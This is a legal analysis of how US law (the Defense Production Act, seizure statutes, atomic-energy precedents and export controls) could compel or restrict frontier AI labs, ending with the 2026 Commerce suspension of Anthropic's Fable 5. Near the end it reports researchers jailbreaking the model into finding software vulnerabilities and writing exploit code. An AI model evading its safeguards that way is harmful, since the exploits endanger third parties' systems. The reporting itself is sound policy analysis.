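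Neither court had to interpret the Defense Production Act, but the litigation suggests how a challenge to a rated order might go. The Pentagon had made no real search for a milder measure, which badly hurt its case in California. Title I does not require such a search before the government issues a rated order, so a lab would lose one of its best arguments. A lab could still claim that an order was retaliation for its public statements, but the outcome is hard to predict because the two courts reached opposite findings on retaliation.

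### Priority access to an existing model

Rozenshtein's main point is that the answer depends on what the government demands. The easiest demand to defend would be that Anthropic supply the government ahead of other customers, with Claude as it already sells it and on the usual terms. The power to demand this is well established, but using it would not have settled the dispute because the Pentagon already had access to Claude.

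The demand becomes harder to defend if the government wants a model that the lab has never sold. The Commerce Department's rules on rated orders, in 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), allow a company to refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". A company may also refuse an order for an item it makes only for its own use, if it has sold none in the past two years. A lab that keeps its best model for internal research could rely on both exceptions. This is a serious gap if the government fears that labs will withhold their most advanced systems.

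However, the exceptions apply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. If it does, the lab might have to argue that the statute itself doesn't cover products a company has never offered.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily supply. Baker replies that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it is not. His reading is persuasive for a company that would have to build something new, but less so for a lab with a finished model on its own servers, which it can plainly supply.

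### The same model without the contractual limits

In February 2026 the Pentagon most likely wanted the existing Claude without Anthropic's restrictions on its use. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) describes the aim as forcing the company to give up its guardrails. Whether the Act allows this depends largely on whether Claude without the restrictions is the same product.

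The government would argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same product Anthropic already sells, because the weights and capabilities would not change. Lin's finding that the restrictions were purely contractual supports this argument. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. It could also cite the rule that lets a supplier reject a buyer who won't accept its "regularly established terms of sale". Lin's finding that the two restrictions had been in Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon from the start supports that defense.

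The government could avoid the rules on rated orders by using its allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate. Rozenshtein thinks this language slightly favours the government, although he quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's view that neither side's case is a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the designation, so his concession to the government carries some weight.

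Allocation nevertheless fits poorly here, because the government has mostly used it to divide up goods in short supply, such as copper. Computing time may be scarce, but permission to use a model for surveillance doesn't run out when another customer has it. A court could easily read "conditions" as the terms on which the government distributes a scarce service, without allowing the government to rewrite any contract it dislikes.

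Anthropic could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of vast economic or political significance. Rozenshtein cites *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, as a recent use of the doctrine. The case is a weaker precedent than it first seems, because only three of the six justices who found that the emergency powers statute did not authorise the tariffs relied on the doctrine. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough.

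The government can credibly reply that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act expressly to let presidents direct private companies, so some compulsion is unsurprising. It can also cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case and has argued that the doctrine does not belong in national security cases. The doctrine would therefore be a weak objection to an order for priority access to an existing model. The objection becomes stronger as the government moves towards deciding what a lab must build or how the whole industry may use its chips.

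### A retrained model

Removing the contractual limits might not give the government what it wants, because the model itself may refuse a task. The D.C. Circuit's concern about Claude's training suggests that such refusals matter. The Pentagon could then order Anthropic to train a version without them.

This looks much more like a new product. Lin notes in the order that developers can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and have to train a new one to replace it. That supports Anthropic, but the government could answer that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. It could add that Anthropic already makes special models for national security customers, so tailoring Claude to the government's needs is a service the company performs.

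Rozenshtein compares the situation with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to use the All Writs Act to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In a New York case a judge refused, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The All Writs Act only fills gaps in courts' procedural powers, while the Defense Production Act gives the government power to compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position. Judges may still hesitate to make a company build something that contradicts the purpose of its product.

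A lab could also object on free speech grounds. If it expresses its values by deciding what its model will refuse to do, an order to remove those refusals forces it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The argument is plausible for a chatbot that discusses politics with the public. It seems weaker for a model that sorts satellite images inside a classified network, where no reader would take the output for Anthropic's opinion. No court has settled whether AI training is protected expression.

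An order to retrain a model would also be hard to enforce in practice. It can require a company to deliver the model by a certain date, but if the company failed, a judge would struggle to tell whether it had really tried. The Act doesn't conscript individual researchers, who may work slowly or leave, as jhallard's scenario suggests.

Many of these arguments may never reach a judge, because the government may get what it wants by threatening an order. Baker observes that the mere availability of a legal power can be enough leverage. An unclear statute adds to that leverage, because a company that can't predict the result in court has more reason to give in. In February Anthropic was already isolated, since other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work and xAI had done so for classified work. If the government did issue an order, Bullock expects that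 a lab would comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

### Supply without ownership

A Title I order creates a contract or changes its priority. The government pays for the product or service, while the company keeps its shares, buildings and model weights and can serve other customers with its remaining capacity. The president would need another law to take over the company. The Act once had a separate title for requisition, but Congress let it lapse. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills.

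The government could still gain a near-monopoly by controlling chips, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario of a state project that takes most of the compute. Under Title I, the president would first make the two findings that 50 U.S.C. 4511(b) requires. The Commerce Department could then order chip makers to reserve their output for rated orders, or limit how many chips may go to a given use. The labs would keep everything they own but fall behind as their hardware aged.

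The findings would be hard to justify. AI chips may well be scarce and critical, but the second finding requires that defence needs would otherwise cause serious hardship in the civilian market. Congress allowed rationing to spread a shortage more fairly, so a president who used it to deprive private labs of chips would cause the hardship the provision was meant to limit.

The Commerce Department's own rules also limit allocation to cases in which rated orders can't meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. Suppliers must share the burden fairly, and none should have to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. These limits work somewhat like a necessity test, although the department could rewrite them.

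The government might also claim that it can allocate computing time without making the stricter findings, because those apply to a "material". A chip is clearly a material, but cloud computing looks more like a service, and a data centre is a facility. The labs could reply that the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to the use of materials. The question is open, and it matters because many labs rent their compute.

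The government could achieve the same result more slowly by placing rated orders for chips until little was left for other buyers. But it would have to pay for the chips, and Congress would have to appropriate the money, which gives legislators a check that an allocation order might avoid.

In September 2026 Trump said that the Defense Production Act and other existing laws could rein in AI threats. Experts warned that nobody had tested such tools on frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Officials can use the Act to discover a threat through reports and to secure computing power for a response. But Title I is about getting things made and delivered. Using it to stop a dangerous training run would probably mean allocating the lab's computing time to someone else, an indirect way to do what Congress could authorise explicitly.

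### The deadline of 11 December 2026

The Act's compulsory powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they were due to lapse at the end of September 2026. On 3 September Trump signed H.R. 6500, a stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December. The Trucker reported that the law also extends several expiring authorities, including those on defence production.

The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected Congress to pass either a large package of laws before that date or another short extension, perhaps into January or March 2027. The outcome became harder to predict after Democrats won both chambers. They will take control in January, which leaves the outgoing Republican majority little time for its own priorities. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the future of the annual defence bill uncertain and says Democrats have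 promised close oversight of the Pentagon's contracts and investments.

If the deadline passed without renewal, the president could no longer issue rated orders or allocate chips under the Act, use Title III, or demand information under Title VII. Companies that obeyed earlier orders would keep their protection, the provisions on voluntary agreements would stay in force, and contracts already made under the Act would remain valid. If a crisis happened soon after a lapse, the government might have too little control over AI infrastructure.

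Rozenshtein wants Congress to renew the Act and also set its own rules for military AI. If the law had already limited autonomous weapons and surveillance, he argues, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the armed forces and the threat would never have arisen. The Act's expiry date gives Congress a regular occasion to add such rules, but while the Act is in force, Title I sets no date by which a rated order must end or the president must justify it again.

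## Seizing private plants under United States law

A rated order leaves the owner in charge of the business. If the company refuses the order, or officials want to run the machines themselves, the government needs a separate power to take possession. The president has no general power to seize domestic industry. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

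### The steel seizure

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and their workers could not agree on a new contract. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, and the union postponed its strike. In March 1952 the Board recommended terms that the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, directing his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer made the companies' own presidents his operating managers. The companies could still pay dividends, but Sawyer could set the terms of employment, and he was to return the mills once defence no longer required government control. The arrangement resembled a trusteeship more than a confiscation. Truman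 reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and said he would accept whatever Congress decided, but Congress took no action.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government produced strong evidence of an emergency. The Secretary of Defense swore that 84% of the national output of certain alloy steels went into military goods, and the companies did not contest the figures. On 2 June, 55 days after the order, the Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had acted unlawfully.

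Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, did not dispute the emergency, but he held that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government admitted that no statute authorized this seizure, and Black found no authority for it in the Constitution. The president's command of the armed forces did not entitle him to take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production.

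Congress had in fact given Truman other tools:

- The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him ask a court to suspend a strike for up to 80 days. Congress had rejected an amendment that would have added a power of seizure.
- The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him order steel for the armed forces and seize a plant that refused or failed to deliver it. The government had placed no such orders with the mills.
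- The Defense Production Act let him requisition equipment and condemn land and buildings, meaning acquire them through a court for payment. The government's lawyers called its seizure provisions "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

The companies also had to show that they needed an injunction and could not wait for damages. The Court accepted that the harm from the government running a going business would be hard to measure, and it doubted that owners could recover compensation for an unauthorised seizure. A frontier lab whose training run had just stopped could make the same argument.

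### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, which later courts have used as their main guide to disputes over presidential power. He sorted such disputes into three categories:

1. Congress has authorised the president's action, expressly or by implication. The president then has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger faces a heavy burden.
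2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called "a zone of twilight", and the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

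Jackson put the steel seizure in category 3. The government had conceded that Congress had never authorised it, which ruled out category 1. Category 2 was unavailable because Congress had already set procedures for supplying the armed forces and handling major strikes.

The case therefore forbids the president to seize domestic industry on his own authority when Congress has chosen other means, but it leaves Congress wide freedom to authorise seizures. Black thought Congress's power to permit "the taking of private property for public use" was beyond question. Justice William Douglas added that the decision should be left to Congress because the government must pay for what it takes, and only Congress can raise the money.

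The majority was less united about emergencies for which Congress has made no plan. Justice Tom Clark thought the president has independent power in a grave crisis if Congress has laid down no procedure. Justice Harold Burton left open what the president might do about an imminent invasion or threatened attack. Justice Felix Frankfurter did not decide whether the president could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. A future president could cite these opinions, along with the three dissenters' views, as some support for a seizure in such an emergency.

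Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued in dissent that Truman had only kept the mills open until Congress could decide. He objected to a "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency, in which the president may only ask Congress for help. He also pointed to a long history of presidents acting first, including Lincoln's seizure of railway and telegraph lines during the Civil War. Frankfurter examined the same history and found only three comparable precedents, all between June and December 1941. The others rested on statutes or took place in a declared war or the Civil War. Frankfurter's count is more useful for a peacetime seizure of a data centre because it separates what presidents did alone from what Congress had allowed.

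### Wartime seizures with a statute

President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a 1916 law that allowed the government to take transport systems in wartime. The government returned them in 1920.

In July 1918 Congress let President Wilson take possession of any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system for the duration of the war. Wilson's proclamation, reprinted with the law in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), took every telegraph and telephone system in the country, with all equipment and supplies, and put the Postmaster General in charge. Managers and employees were to continue as before unless he ordered otherwise. As with the steel mills, much of the business ran normally under government control. But the 1918 law named the industry, required just compensation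 and set the formal exchange of ratifications of the peace treaty as the end date.

In June 1941, before the United States entered the war, Franklin Roosevelt seized a strike-bound North American Aviation aircraft plant in California. Jackson, then Attorney General, defended the seizure by citing the president's combined powers. When Truman's lawyers cited it eleven years later to defend the seizure of the steel mills, Jackson replied that the aircraft plant had been under contract to the government and held government-owned machinery, and that its owners had all but consented. He also said that his earlier advocacy shouldn't bind him as a judge. A data centre full of government-owned servers would be closer to the aircraft plant than to the steel mills.

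Roosevelt seized the coal mines in 1943, shortly before Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act. That law covered plants, mines and other facilities equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining". The case that tested those words involved Montgomery Ward, a department store and mail-order company that had refused to obey the War Labor Board in a dispute over which union represented its workers. Roosevelt took its Chicago properties in April 1944, returned them after a union election, and seized its properties across the country in December.

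The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that the Act applied to the mail-order company, reversing a federal trial judge who had ruled against the government. A mail-order company is hard to see as a factory or a mine, and a congressional committee that investigated the Chicago seizure assumed the Act did not cover it. The Supreme Court later vacated the Seventh Circuit's judgment as moot because the government had returned the properties. The judgment therefore isn't binding precedent, but it shows how far judges may stretch the word "production" in wartime.

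Frankfurter counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had authorised seizures of production, transport, communications or storage facilities. Congress limited every grant to a set period or a defined emergency, and often required that the owner had refused an order or that negotiations had failed. Some laws set a deadline for returning the property, such as 60 days after the plant was working properly again. In these statutes, Congress settled most of the questions that a legal test for AI infrastructure has to address.

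### The requisition title that lapsed

Title II of the Defense Production Act used to let the president requisition equipment, supplies and materials for national defence if he met a strict necessity test. He first had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source would do, and that he had exhausted all other ways of getting the property on fair terms. After a 1951 amendment, the government had to bring condemnation proceedings in court to take land and buildings.

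The Defense Production Act no longer contains a general power to requisition a company's machines, because Title II, which granted that power, expired in 1953. Baker (2021) notes in *A DPA for the 21st Century* that only three of the Act's original seven titles remain, and that the mere mention of the Act led some people to see it as a way to nationalise industry.

When Title II lapsed, the government lost a power that might have suited AI hardware well. Title II let it take the use of equipment, such as servers, without acquiring the company. Its necessity test would also have protected a lab better than Title I does.

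### The powers that remain

Congress has left several narrower powers in force.

| Power | Trigger | What the government may take | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A producer refuses or fails to fill an order for articles or materials authorised exclusively for the armed forces | Any "plant, mine, or other facility" of that producer | Notice to Congress and a 60-day wait for orders above $25 million; fair rental |
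| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War or imminent war, and the owner refuses an order | A plant that makes arms or necessary military supplies, or could readily be converted to do so | Fair rental; production only for needs in war or imminent war |
| 47 U.S.C. 606(c) | A proclaimed war, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency | Use or control of radio stations and some other transmitters, or their closure | Just compensation for use; no fixed end date |
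| 47 U.S.C. 606(d) | A proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States | Use or control of wire communication facilities, or their closure | Just compensation for use; ends within six months after the war or threat |
| Vesting power, 50 U.S.C. 1702 | Armed hostilities, or an attack by a foreign country or foreign nationals | Property of foreigners whom the president finds to have taken part or helped | No power over property that belongs only to Americans |

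Section 3816 of the U.S. Code, *Utilization of industry*, is the current form of the Selective Service Act provision that Truman never used. An official who places an order under this section must tell the company so. If the company "refuses or fails" to deliver, even through no fault of its own, the president may take immediate possession of its plant and operate it. Wilful refusal is also a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison. The section sets no date for returning the plant.

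The 60-day wait is a serious obstacle in a fast-moving crisis. The count excludes Congress's longer breaks, so the wait can last well over two months. The $25 million threshold dates from 1973 and is less than 0.1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for the Abilene campus, so an order for a large share of a frontier data centre would probably exceed it. The section also lets either chamber block an order, but the Supreme Court struck down one-chamber vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so that check may no longer work.

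The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* provision, 10 U.S.C. 4882 (formerly 10 U.S.C. 2538), has no 60-day wait, but it requires war or imminent war and an outright refusal. The text doesn't define "imminent" or specify who decides whether war is imminent.

Under section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606), the president may take control of wire facilities or close them even if no company has refused a government order. He must first proclaim a threat of war and consider the step necessary for national security. The statute provides for Congress to end that control early by a resolution of both chambers. The House committee stressed that the resolution would not need the president's signature, but this makes it legally vulnerable after *INS v. Chadha*, which held that Congress must present legislative acts to the president.

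The vesting power in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act is different because it lets the government acquire title as well as possession. The Supreme Court limited the Act's reach in the tariff case. The Act's ordinary powers let the president freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest, but the owner keeps the title. To confiscate the property, the president must also find that the foreign owner planned, authorised, aided or engaged in hostilities or an attack against the United States. President George W. Bush used the vesting power in 2003 against Iraqi state assets in the United States.

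The vesting power could apply to an American data centre owned by a hostile state, or to that state's shares in an American AI lab. It gives no power over the lab's American shareholders. It is unsettled whether a cyberattack counts as an "attack" for this purpose.

### Is a data centre a plant?

A chip factory is plainly a plant. It manufactures a physical product that the armed forces use, so both section 3816 and section 4882 could cover it. A data centre is harder to classify because it turns electricity into computation, which customers usually receive over a network.

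The government's best argument under section 3816 rests on the phrase "other facility". A data centre is a facility in ordinary speech, and the section also covers a facility that the government could "readily" convert to the required production. But the facility must be able to produce "articles or materials", whereas Title I of the Defense Production Act, as Baker quotes it, refers to "materials, services, and facilities". A court may ask why Congress left the word "services" out of section 3816 if it wanted the section to cover them.

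Officials could answer that a trained model is a finished product and that the data centre produces it. They could cite the *Montgomery Ward* appeal to show that a broad reading is possible, although a court today might give more weight to dictionary definitions than judges did in 1945. The argument is stronger for an order to deliver a model than for an order to supply 90 days of computing time, which looks like a service. Section 4882 is a worse fit because it refers to plants that "manufacture" supplies. No court has decided whether either provision covers a data centre.

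Seizure is also harder to justify when a lab rents its compute. Section 3816 allows the government to seize a facility "of such person", meaning the company that received the order, so a lab's refusal doesn't clearly let the government take the cloud company's building. Officials would have to place an order with the cloud company, which might well accept, giving them computing time but no ground for seizure.

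### Is it a communications station?

A cloud company sends and receives large amounts of data, so the government might turn to section 706 of the FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934). The Act defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signs, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, including the facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission".

The definition clearly covers a data centre's fibre links and probably its routers. It fits the chips less well, because it requires the computing to be incidental to the transmission. When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the message is transmitted so that the chips can compute an answer. The government's case is weakest for a training cluster, where most of the data moves between machines in the same building. It is stronger for servers whose main job is to carry messages.

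No court has ruled on whether a cloud facility counts as a station, and the legislative history offers some support for both sides. Before Congress added wire facilities to the section in January 1942, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce noted that companies in other lines of business owned thousands of miles of wire. A cloud company therefore isn't exempt just because it isn't a telephone company. But the committee was concerned with communication lines, and it said that supporting the bill did not mean approving of government ownership or control as a general policy.

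The power to close a facility may matter more for AI than the power to use it. During a threat of war, the president could try to cut a data centre's external connections and have the network equipment removed. That might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it wouldn't stop a training run inside the building.

### Model weights and whole labs

None of these provisions mentions model weights, and permission to operate a plant for production does not clearly include permission to copy the weights stored there. Officials might instead order the weights as an "article". Section 3816 would have an advantage over a rated order here, because it has no exception for a product the company has never sold. Officials would still need to persuade a court that weights, which are numbers, count as an article, and that Congress had authorised the purchase of the weights exclusively for the armed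 forces.

Section 3816 fits a whole AI lab even less well. Truman's order covered the "plants, facilities, and other property" of the steel companies. Section 3816 covers a facility and expressly preserves state and federal labour laws, and it gives the government no shares, no contracts with customers and no claim on researchers who resign. Congress could write a broader power, as it did in the 1918 law on telegraphs and telephones, which covered entire systems. Wilson kept the managers of those systems in place. No statute now in force gives the president that kind of control over a domestic AI company.

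### Two orders for the same data centre

Suppose the Pentagon needs a private data centre for 90 days after a cyberattack, and the American operator refuses to rent it out. The president signs a seizure order that cites only his powers as president and commander in chief.

Without a statute, category 1 is unavailable. The government would argue for category 2, since Congress has never legislated on emergency access to AI compute and let its general requisition title expire. The operator would reply that Congress has legislated on how to obtain military supplies. The president could have issued a rated order or used section 3816 but did neither. Truman did nearly the same thing, so *Youngstown* points to category 3 and the operator should win.

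The government would have a better chance if an attack were still under way and the order lapsed after two weeks unless Congress approved it, because Burton and Frankfurter left such cases open. It would also have a better chance if it seized the plant to stop a model that its developers could no longer control. The supply statutes don't deal with that danger, so the president could more credibly claim that Congress had been silent and that the seizure fell in category 2, though he could still lose.

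Suppose the president uses section 3816. The Pentagon has money that Congress set aside for military computing. It places an order with the operator, cites the section, notifies Congress and waits 60 days. The operator still refuses, and the president takes possession. If a court accepts that computing time is an article or material, he is in category 1. If the court decides that computing time is a service, he has exceeded the limits Congress set and may fall into category 3.

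Justice Clark's opinion in *Youngstown* cites *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had authorised the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but the navy, on the president's instructions, seized a ship sailing from one. The Court held the seizure unlawful because Congress had specified which ships the navy could take. A court could likewise hold a seizure unlawful if the president relied on a statute about plants to take something that is not a plant.

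Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law that named data centres and allowed the president to requisition their use for 90 days after an attack. A seizure within those terms would fall in category 1, which Jackson said carried "the strongest of presumptions". The operator could still demand just compensation and object that the facts required by the law did not exist, but it could no longer argue that Congress had not authorised such seizures.

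## Public control of secrets, materials and model weights

*Youngstown* left Congress free to put an industry under public control by statute. Congress had already done this for atomic energy in 1946, and calls for a Manhattan-style AI project draw on the same history. The atomic laws controlled both a physical material and the knowledge of how to use it, and model weights are more like the knowledge than the material.

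### Public ownership of the atom

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, title to all fissionable material in the United States, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Anyone who lawfully produced such material later would receive just compensation but could not keep it. The Commission also became the sole owner of the plants that made the material, except research facilities that the Commission judged could not produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private companies still did much of the work. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium plant at Hanford under contract.

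In the Act, Congress decided that the material was too dangerous for any private owner, so officials didn't have to find that a particular owner was careless or disloyal. The rule was hard to apply selectively, but it depended on a clear definition of the material.

Congress treated information in a similar way. The Act restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would be safe. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the start, whereas a government document normally becomes secret when an official classifies it. Read literally, the rule covers a physicist who works out a bomb design at home without seeing a government document.

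After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the 1946 Act no longer protected an American monopoly. In February 1954 President Eisenhower told Congress that useful nuclear power was within reach and that the law should allow private investment and cooperation with allies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the state monopoly on reactors by letting companies own and operate them under licence. The government kept title to the fuel, and Congress declared government ownership of it essential to the country's defence and security.

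Congress repealed that declaration in 1964, when it allowed private ownership of nuclear material. Supporters argued that licences already controlled who could hold the material and what they could do with it, and that a commercial industry should pay for its own fuel. Plutonium was still as dangerous as before, but Congress concluded that licensing could provide the security without public ownership. The repeal is a useful precedent for arguing that a government should try strict licensing before nationalising a lab.

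### Recapture in an emergency

Section 108 of the 1954 Act, now 42 U.S.C. 2138, also lets the regulator, today the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, suspend licences, recapture nuclear material, and enter and operate licensed plants. It may do this only after Congress declares war or a national emergency, and only while the war or emergency lasts. The Commission must also find the step necessary to the common defence and security, and the government must pay just compensation for any damage.

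This is a model of a narrow trigger, because Congress decides whether there is an emergency and the regulator decides whether a particular plant matters, so neither can take over a reactor alone. The regulator also knows where the plants are, because it licensed them. But Congress last declared war in 1942, and a national emergency declared by the president would not be enough. A fast cyberattack might do its damage before both chambers had voted.

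The Act's section on revoking licences, 42 U.S.C. 2236, lets the regulator recapture material or operate a plant before the usual hearing if it finds the case to be of "extreme importance" to national defence or to public health and safety. The regulator must pay for using the plant. An AI law that copied only section 108 would omit this safeguard against too little control.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

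The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a private invention secret without buying it. The patent office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency head concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the head of the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Wilful disclosure is punishable by up to two years in prison.

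The harm standard is loose, because the agency doesn't have to show that the harm would be serious or that a milder restriction would fail. The main protection is that an order lasts for up to one year, and the agency must make a fresh finding to renew it. But an order in force during a presidential national emergency continues until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's Korean War emergency remained in effect until 1978, so for decades officials could keep inventions secret without the yearly review.

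An inventor may claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any government use of the invention, if the application would otherwise have led to a patent. The inventor applies to the agency that requested the order and can sue if the two sides don't agree on a sum. It is hard to prove what a secret invention would have earned.

The Act could cover a chip design or a training method, but it would do little to prevent the release of model weights. Officials learn of inventions through patent applications, and frontier labs generally protect their weights as trade secrets instead.

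### The 2025 rule on model weights

The government can impose export controls whether or not anyone has applied for a patent. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled model weights directly (King & Spalding, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, 2025). According to JD Supra, the rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to any destination. It also covered some weights produced abroad with chips made using American technology, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception for most exports. The rule did not control open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

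In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Sources differ on the rule's current status. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the administration had given up the only rule written for model weights by the time it decided to act against a particular model a year later.

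### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards against cyberattacks and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Freifeld and Shepardson, who saw a copy, report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend exports of both models worldwide and to all foreign nationals. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Legally, the order was a licence requirement. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but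 not American users.

Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

The stated reason was an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Gizmodo notes that the letter did not mention cybersecurity. Yet Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, said the company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of one.

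Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

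The suspension ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for trusted partners to use Mythos. He dropped the licence requirement for entities listed in an annex, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable the next day.

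By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Lutnick's final letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to consider reimposing the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

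Several important facts remain unconfirmed. Commerce has not published the evidence for its finding about military intelligence, and the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments are secret. Reuters' claim that officials had approved Fable's launch comes from an unnamed person close to the company. There is no proof that the order was further punishment for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms, although Just Security reports that some observers suspected it was.

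### Did Commerce have the power?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a licence because of a risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce often uses these notices, known as "is informed" letters, to stop sales of chip equipment to specific Chinese customers.

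The order was much broader than the risk it described. It used a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to impose a licence requirement that covered even a Canadian accountant. Commerce could argue that an online service can't easily tell an accountant from a spy using a false identity, but that would not explain why it gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to find a narrower solution.

The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Mayer Brown also points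 to the pending Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce authority over remote access. Congress would have little need for the bill if Commerce already had that authority.

The government's best reply is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign labs of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers that the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of ordinary software as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is persuasive, though it would weaken if distillation became cheap and accurate.

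Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. His case for that authority is strongest for the weights, which he describes as "the actual technology item". An order barring Anthropic from giving foreigners the weights would have had a firmer legal basis than the June order. But it would not have addressed the jailbreak, since the Amazon researchers needed only ordinary access.

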